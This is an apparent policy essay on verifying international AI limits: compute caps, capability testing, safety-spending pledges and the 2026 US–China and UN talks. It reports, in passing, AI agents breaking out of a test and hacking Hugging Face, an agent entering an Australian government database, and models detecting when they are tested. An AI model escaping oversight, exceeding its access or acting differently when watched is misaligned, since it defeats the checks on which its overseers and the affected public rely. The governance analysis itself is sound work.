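Suppose a power meter shows what looks like training on the first afternoon of the secret run. MIRI's draft gives the suspected state several days to explain itself, so the run could finish before the explanation was due. Inspectors could prevent the breach only if they could have the chips switched off before the dispute was settled, as the draft allows at registered sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the one reliable last resort. But a false alarm would then interrupt an innocent company's business, and operators would soon object if that happened often.

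Governments may also hesitate to accuse each other, as they have under the Chemical Weapons Convention. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, proposes that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection. No state would then have to accuse a powerful rival or its ally.

After the shutdown, inspectors would compare the power readings with the declared jobs, sample the records for those hours and question the staff. A mismatch would prove that the declaration was false, but not that the hidden work exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty can avoid a dispute over the size of the hidden work by making the false declaration itself a breach. War on the Rocks considers an agreement of this kind between the United States and China that would forbid any run above a threshold unless the state declared it in advance and allowed monitoring. Baker and colleagues suggest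 that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

### Why a capability limit is harder to check

Suppose the treaty forbids AI systems that can meaningfully automate AI research, whatever compute they used. Inspectors then have to test the model instead of adding up operations, and they first have to be sure the developer has given them the right one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside secure hardware that can confirm the model is the same one the developer uses, though they doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined state.

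A success proves that the model has the ability, but failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks it. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate on such attempts is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, somebody who tried 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. A cleverer prompt or better software tools might also bring out an ability that the testers missed. Scher concludes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and adds that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Even the basic methods are unsettled, as NIST (2026), the American standards agency, described only a "preliminary consensus" among national AI institutes on how to run automated evaluations.

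Further training can also make a correct result out of date. Inspectors might test a model in March and find that it can't plan a machine-learning experiment. In April the developer trains it on thousands of worked experiments, using a hundredth of the original compute, and it learns to plan one. Under a compute cap, inspectors could add April's operations to the total, which never falls, but under a capability limit they have to test the model again after every change. They may also have to retest an unchanged model, because some systems perform better when they have more computing time to work on an answer. For this reason, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training a model and running it may stop being a reliable boundary for rules.

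Scher suggests checking things that probably influence the capability. A treaty might, for example, cap computer code at 5% of the training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. These limits are easier to audit, but like the compute cap they are proxies. Capability tests could still be useful under a compute cap, because an unexplained jump in a model's scores would give inspectors a reason to look for hidden training.

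### A pledge to spend a third on safety

A spending pledge can be harder to verify than it looks. Governments already publish budgets and employ auditors, but a state can relabel existing projects as safety work. Suppose a state spends $10 billion a year on AI research, including $1 billion on safety before the pledge (all figures are invented). It then moves $2 billion of existing projects into the safety category without changing them, and cuts something else to fund $0.4 billion of new safety work.

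reported safety share = (1 + 2 + 0.4) ÷ 10 = 34%

actual safety share = (1 + 0.4) ÷ 10 = 14%

new effort = 0.4 ÷ 10 = 4%

The state reports that it has kept its promise, though only 4% of the budget has changed direction. The $2 billion was only relabelled as safety spending. The $0.4 billion went to new projects, but the ministry might have planned some of them anyway, so the pledge's additionality, meaning the amount that would not have gone to safety without it, may be less than $0.4 billion. An auditor can see what the state spent but not what it would have spent without the treaty.

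A state could also reach a third without relabelling anything. If it moved $5.8 billion of other AI research into a military budget that the pledge did not cover, the $1.4 billion of actual safety work would be a third of the remaining $4.2 billion. Similarly, a government could leave the most dangerous research to private firms and count only its own grants.

Climate finance has already produced a dispute of this kind. Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year to poorer ones by 2020. The OECD counted $83.3 billion for that year, while Oxfam put the real value at $21 billion to $24.5 billion. Oxfam counted only the subsidy in each loan and discounted projects it thought had little to do with climate. Both had access to much the same reports but disagreed about what should count.

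The record for AI safety is thin and discouraging. Baker and colleagues note that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of their commitments to invest in safety. Outsiders can't check how Anthropic divides its compute, since the company dropped that part of METR's assessment. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief by scientific advisers, says that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. But for a spending pledge, the state's own report may be almost the only evidence.

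### Making the pledge checkable

The parties could start by agreeing on a definition of safety research and having independent auditors apply it to a sample of projects, much as inspectors sample computing jobs. In the invented example, $2 billion of the $3.4 billion in claimed safety money is relabelled, so if projects were equal in size, a random sample of ten would almost certainly include a relabelled one. Proving that the label is wrong would be harder. Re-running a computing job shows whether the record was true, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a project counts as safety research. For instance, training models to follow instructions makes them less likely to do harm and also easier to sell.

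A clear list of what counts would help, even if it left out some good research. The parties could also fix a base year, apply the same definition to it, and promise an increase in dollars. In the example, the state would promise to raise its safety spending from $1 billion to $3.3 billion. Shrinking the rest of its budget would then not help it meet the promise. It might still understate its safety work in the base year to make the later increase look larger, so the auditors would have to examine that year too.

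A treaty could also measure safety research by its share of compute. If inspectors already monitor chips to enforce the cap, the same records could show how much computing each research team used. This would stop a ministry from counting salaries and buildings that have little to do with safety. But the records wouldn't show whether an experiment was for safety, so somebody would still have to judge its purpose. Some of the most useful safety research also needs few chips, and a rule based on compute would encourage states to fund whatever research used the most.

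Pooled funds largely solve the problem of relabelling. Each state pays an agreed sum into a common account, as donors do under the Montreal Protocol, and a joint board chooses the projects. The payment is an obligation of result, and anyone can check whether the money arrived. A state can still offset part of its payment by cutting its own safety programmes. If it paid $2.3 billion into the fund and ended its $1 billion of safety work at home, total safety spending would rise by only $1.3 billion. The parties could limit this by requiring each state to keep its national spending at the base-year level.

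Donors can also pay for results. For example, they could promise $200 million for a power sensor that catches 99% of hidden training in a trial where independent teams try to fool it. It wouldn't matter whether the developers called their work safety research, and the donors would pay nothing for a sensor that failed. This works for tools with a measurable purpose, but it works badly for an open question, such as how to control a system more intelligent than its makers, because no one yet knows what test a solution would have to pass.

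If two governments run a joint project in the same laboratory, each can see who turned up, how many chips they used and what they worked on. A state that relabelled an old project would have to persuade foreign colleagues to work on it. The staff could still disagree about whether the research was useful, and a government could send its weaker researchers, but it would be hard to pass off $2 billion of ordinary product development as safety work.

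### When a joint project helps to enforce a ban

A joint project helps a ban most when it develops ways to check compliance. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. If Chinese and American engineers built a power meter together, neither government would have to accept a sealed device from its rival. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that even a national American project to build AGI should include a verification team, with international collaboration on standards.

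Some in the industry want this. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo has an interest because it builds verification hardware, and it hosted the chip that Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson used.

A joint laboratory can also help with verification by bringing chips and experts into one monitored place. Each state would learn who the other's leading researchers were and might notice if several of them suddenly stopped coming. Their absence would be weak evidence, since people change jobs for many reasons, but it could help investigators decide where to look. The states would learn nothing from the laboratory about a secret site whose staff had never taken part.

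The same kind of project can hide a breach, because safety research gives a state a respectable reason to own chips, employ experts and train capable models. Scientists may need to give a model a dangerous ability to study how to control it. If a state reserved a third of its 10,000-chip data centre for safety research and exempted that part from monitoring, the exempt chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine days. The Soviet bioweapons programme Biopreparat claimed to make vaccines, and that cover lasted for years while nobody had the right to inspect it.

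The overlap is greatest when AI systems do the safety research. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a state AGI project to plan how it would use automated researchers to improve safety as well as capabilities. A system able to do that work could probably do other AI research too, which MacAskill's red line is meant to control. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a board limit the system's authority and require closer oversight as the system sped up research.

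A treaty could reduce these risks by counting the project's training runs towards the cap and monitoring its chips like all others. It could also let foreign staff into every part of the project, including the computer rooms. If some experiments had to exceed the cap, the parties could approve each one beforehand and keep the resulting model inside the building. Research on verification carries a smaller risk of the same kind because people who want to evade the checks can read it too, as Scher acknowledges.

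## What governments agreed on AI in 2026

Governments talked about AI much more in 2026 than in earlier years, but they promised little. The most specific commitments came from the United States and China, whose presidents met three times between May and November. None of these commitments is a treaty, and no inspector checks whether the two countries keep them.

### A promise to talk

When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, their governments had held no official dialogue on AI for two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The subject had become more urgent in April, when Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart talks in their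 Brookings Institution essay, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

The two governments described the summit's result differently. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep such models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue". An agreement to hold talks is neither a red line nor a positive agreement in any useful sense, because both governments could attend every meeting without changing how they or their companies develop AI.

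In July, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time, in Geneva. The General Assembly had created it in 2025, together with a scientific panel, and limited both to non-military AI. Every country can speak at the dialogue, but it ends with a summary by its chairs, so delegates could not adopt a red line there. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines had hoped that states would at least use the meeting to consult on a list of red lines.

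### An appeal, a declaration and an incident channel

On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, addressed his appeal for red lines to the countries that host AI developers or belong to their supply chains, though he can only ask states to negotiate. He suggested that one line might be AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, which Stanciuc quotes him as calling "AI that is too powerful". This is more specific than most of the Global Call's examples, and at least one system had apparently crossed the line already. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

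When world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly two weeks later, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Finland and Norway led 22 countries in adopting a declaration that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute. That principle underlies several proposed red lines, but a developer could not tell from it alone which systems to stop building.

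On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which called the meeting, argued that the Council should address these risks because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

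Xi made a state visit to Washington that week, and the White House announced the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what either side would have to tell the other.

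The two governments used different names for the technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably has no practical effect yet, since the American side uses "super intelligence" for all AI. It could matter a great deal in a treaty that limited superintelligence but not ordinary AI.

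The channel is a small positive agreement, because each government promised to do something that could help the other. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick call might persuade Chinese officials that the attack was an accident. But a channel works better if both sides know when they must use it. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI channel has no published equivalent of the 1971 rule.

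### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". His interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is the main public account of the understanding. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

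This is the closest the two countries came to a red line in 2026. It concerns how AI is used, not which systems an army may own. But Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. A drone that selects and destroys a single truck on its own would break a rule about "any" military decision, but probably not one about "major" actions. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control". An officer who is told that an attack is about to begin is involved in some sense, even if he has no time to stop it.

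Some evidence suggests that China holds a similar view. In September, Xi told Trump at the White House that people must keep control of AI, according to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions than the 2024 statement, but it is less clear what would violate it.

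A spoken promise can bind a state. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given orally to a Danish diplomat. The court knew exactly what the minister had said because he had written it down. For Shenzhen, by contrast, there is no published text and no sign that either president meant to accept a legal duty. No one will check compliance, which would be hard to do without seeing inside the two armies' command systems.

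### A request and a divided vote

On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He told the Security Council that this would require common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and independent oversight, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He repeated his call for negotiations on a binding agreement about lethal autonomous weapons.

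The framework could contain red lines, since a common baseline might forbid releasing a model that fails a certain test. For now, the framework is a request from an official who cannot commit any government. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

The next day, the UN reported that one of the General Assembly's committees had approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft endorses the UN as a place for countries to discuss how civilian AI can help development, and supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Abstentions do not count, so the draft passed with 58% of the yes and no votes, although fewer than half of the participating countries supported it.

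EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) lists the objections. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. The European Union complained that the text tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Norway voted against the draft two months after leading the declaration on human control, so voting against this text did not necessarily mean opposing international limits on AI.

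The draft contains no red lines or funded promises. It still needs approval from the full General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters are recommendations.

| Event in 2026 | Kind of commitment | Does it bind? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: US–China decision to hold talks | Neither | No | Nobody |
| July: UN Global Dialogue in Geneva | Neither; a forum | No | Nobody |
| 7 September: Türk's appeal for red lines | Neither; a request | No | Nobody |
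| 25 September: US–China dialogue | Neither | No | Nobody |
| 25 September: US–China incident channel | Small positive agreement | Politically at most | Each side would notice if the other did not answer |
| 19 November: Shenzhen understanding | Close to a red line on use | Politically at most | Nobody |
| 24 November: Guterres's one-year request | Neither; a request | No | Nobody |
| 25 November: UN committee vote | Neither; supports existing forums | No | Nobody |

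### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call asked for an agreement on red lines to be in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. At the start of December, governments have not begun to negotiate one. The General Assembly still has to vote on the Russian draft, and Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month, but neither event could plausibly produce an enforceable agreement before the deadline.

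States have also missed the organisers' more modest goal of launching treaty talks by December. If they keep to Guterres's timetable, they will have a framework in November 2027, almost a year after that deadline, and it might not include prohibitions.

A year after the Global Call's launch, the UN's rights chief was repeating its central demand, and the Security Council was discussing loss of control over AI. It is hard to say how much of this change the campaign caused, because the summer's incidents would have alarmed governments anyway.

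### Exchange information or negotiate limits?

MacCarthy and Schonander argued in July that the American and Chinese governments should put off negotiations and have their technical experts meet regularly. The experts would exchange methods for testing models and for reducing a few agreed dangers, such as models helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Each country would then act on what it learned, whatever the other did. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and China's policy of publishing its models. Red lines might come later, once some trust exists.

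They have a practical reason for this caution. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent mainly technical experts, China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. A negotiation would give each side more reason to raise its other grievances.

Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Each president already wanted humans to control the decision to use those weapons, so neither made his policy depend on the other's. That approach suits dangers that both governments want to avoid anyway, but it does little about automated AI research, which each may want for itself and would give up only if its rival did the same. Still, an exchange of testing methods would help later negotiators, since inspectors from two countries cannot enforce a limit on capabilities if they measure them differently.

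Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to achieve more. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as seeking agreements that would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also wants the United States to tighten its export controls and keep the largest possible lead, which he believes would not prevent cooperation on safety.

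McGuire's plan at least addresses the technologies that neither country will give up alone. But China would be accepting limits while the United States worked to keep it behind, much as the Soviet Union would have opened its territory in 1946 while the United States kept its bombs. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using safety talks to hold back China's models, because export controls exist for that purpose. McGuire might reply that his constraints apply to both countries. Whether China would find that fair depends on how modest the constraints on the United States are.

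Some proposals fall in between. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wanted the two sides to discuss loss of control and ways to slow the development of the most advanced models, though it did not expect the talks to produce a treaty. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hoped for a crisis mechanism with defined red lines on cyberattacks, biosecurity and stolen models. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than the next phase could achieve. By September, the governments had agreed on something like Triolo's mechanism but had not published any definitions for it.

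### Whether restraint is in each country's interest

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. A simple example, with invented numbers, shows what this claim depends on. Suppose that a country values the possible outcomes as follows:

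| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 6 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 4 | 2 |

Racing alone is worth only 4 because the winner might lose control of what it builds. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when:

6*q* > 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 0.5

The country should therefore hold back if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will. But if racing alone is worth 8, because the government expects to control the technology and dominate its rival, the condition becomes 6*q* > 6*q* + 2, which is never true. The country should then race even if it is certain that the rival will hold back.

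The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a country would gain by getting there first. Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which suggests he thinks that gain is large. Many of the scientists who signed the Global Call would consider it small. In the first version of the game, verification can solve the problem by making each government confident enough in the other. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can limit AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. In the second version, each country would still want to race even with perfect inspection, unless an agreement added penalties or rewards.

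### Existing law, or a crisis

Lawyers have looked for tools that do not require a new treaty. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats warnings from the leaders of AI companies as a reason for urgent international legal work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, formed the Oxford Process with other experts. It wrote statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations against hospitals, elections and infrastructure, and more than 100 leaders in the field signed each one. Koh said that official efforts to develop such norms had stalled, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. The Oxford Process also plans to take up AI.

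The July and September incidents show where this might help. States already have a general duty to try to prevent activities under their control from seriously harming other countries. If an American company's agent enters an Australian government database, lawyers could ask whether the United States had taken reasonable care to regulate the company, without waiting for a treaty or an agreed definition of superintelligence. But expert statements do not bind governments, and such claims usually come after the harm. Existing law also sets no limit on training compute, so it would not stop a company from building a dangerous system.

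In a March 2026 Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues doubt that better-designed summits will solve the problem. They expect rapid progress only when the harm from doing nothing becomes too great, perhaps after AI failures freeze financial markets. They draw on earlier emergencies, including the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. In a crisis, governments tend to carry out existing plans instead of making new ones, so the paper advises them to prepare treaties and technical tools in advance. MIRI's draft is one example of a treaty that governments could have ready.

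The rest of 2026 partly supports them. The decision to hold talks came after the announcement about Mythos, and the Security Council's first meeting on the subject and the incident channel came after the hacking of Hugging Face. But the American government still rejected global rules, so if an accident can change its mind, it would have to be more serious than these events. Waiting for a crisis is also a poor plan for the danger that most worries MIRI, losing control of a superintelligence, because people may not recover from the first time it happens. A government frightened by an accident may also decide to race faster, or to adopt whatever ban is quickest to write.

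### What the United States and China will accept

The United States is willing to talk about AI but not to accept international rules for it. Kratsios wrote in September that his country was committed to dialogue but rejected "a globalist scheme of control", and the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Wilkinson and colleagues see little reason for it to act otherwise, since most of the largest AI companies are American and the government can regulate them whenever it chooses. This is a good explanation of why the United States avoids rules for its own companies, but a weaker one of why it refuses rules that would also bind China, which American law cannot regulate.

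China prefers UN-centred rules combined with help for developing countries. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. An essay on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, calls China the first major power to formally propose such a body. Two months later, at the Security Council, China endorsed multilateral oversight and the United States rejected it. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes this as a reversal of their positions from two years earlier.

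China has practical reasons for this position as well as any principled ones. Developing countries hold most of the votes at the UN, and Chinese companies publish nearly all of their models for anyone to download, so wider use of AI creates more users for them. China's support for oversight also has limits. According to Chatham House, it cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to a model's confidential weights or training. A UN rule that nobody may check would constrain China little. Whether China agrees might therefore depend more on verification methods that disclose only whether a state complies than on the choice of institution.

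### Access for some, bans for others

Many governments at the UN want something different from what campaigners want. In his statement, Aguirre demands licences for AI companies, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. Summing up the September speeches, the president of the General Assembly also mentioned risks but stressed that AI governance must serve developing countries and prevent "a new divide". Cuba said during the November debate that developing countries need a real part in creating AI and writing its rules. Russia similarly presented its draft as a text against a monopoly by a few states and companies (Aleshin, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*).

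One reason for the difference is that people benefit from a ban whether or not their government joins it. If the United States and China stop building superintelligence, Zambia is as safe as they are, and it has no such project to give up. But Zambia gets computing power, trained engineers and a seat at the talks only if somebody provides them, so its diplomats have good reason to spend their effort on access. Zambia abstained in November because no one had secured the money that poorer countries would need to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue.

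Campaigners, by contrast, expect the worst dangers to come from the few companies developing the most advanced AI, and they see the spread of more capable AI as a further risk. Access to chips can also make a ban harder to enforce, because each new data centre gives inspectors another site to monitor.

Countries that want different things can strike a bargain, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, in which developing countries accepted limits on CFCs and richer ones paid for the substitutes. States without leading AI companies could offer to register their large chip clusters, refuse to host training runs that other members have forbidden, and close their markets to companies that break the rules. Without their cooperation, a company could escape a ban by moving to one of these states. In return, the leading countries could pay for training and computing, or give these states access to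 their models.

Anthropic has already tried a small version of such an arrangement. It kept Mythos from the public but let selected organisations use it to protect their systems, and the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. This kind of access helps with defence without requiring the company to give away the model. A treaty could guarantee it to every government that kept the rules. However, Anthropic's programme included no Chinese institutions, and in June the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to its models, then kept the restriction on the most capable one. Other countries would want a guarantee that neither a company nor the US government could withdraw so easily.

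Governments also agree on access more easily when nobody has to pay. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries. It passed without a vote and with American support, but set no funding amounts. The Montreal Protocol's fund, by contrast, has a budget, and enforcement against developing countries depends partly on whether the money arrives. No AI proposal before the UN in 2026 tied access to restraint in this way.

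The main difficulty is that the United States and China would have to sacrifice the most, and neither needs access from anyone else. A bargain with developing countries could stop forbidden projects from spreading, but the United States and China would still need a separate reason to limit themselves. If they kept their own programmes while everyone else accepted limits, the result would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose other members have long complained that the nuclear powers do not keep their side of the bargain.

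Smaller countries cannot easily force an agreement. Many depend on American chips and models, and Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that they will avoid any process that Washington distrusts, particularly one led by China. For some purposes, however, they can download Chinese models without promising anything. Access to American technology is therefore a weaker reward for restraint, unless it includes things a download does not provide, such as computing power or early help against cyberattacks. For the same reason, an offer of access would work best if the United States and China made it together, with the same conditions.
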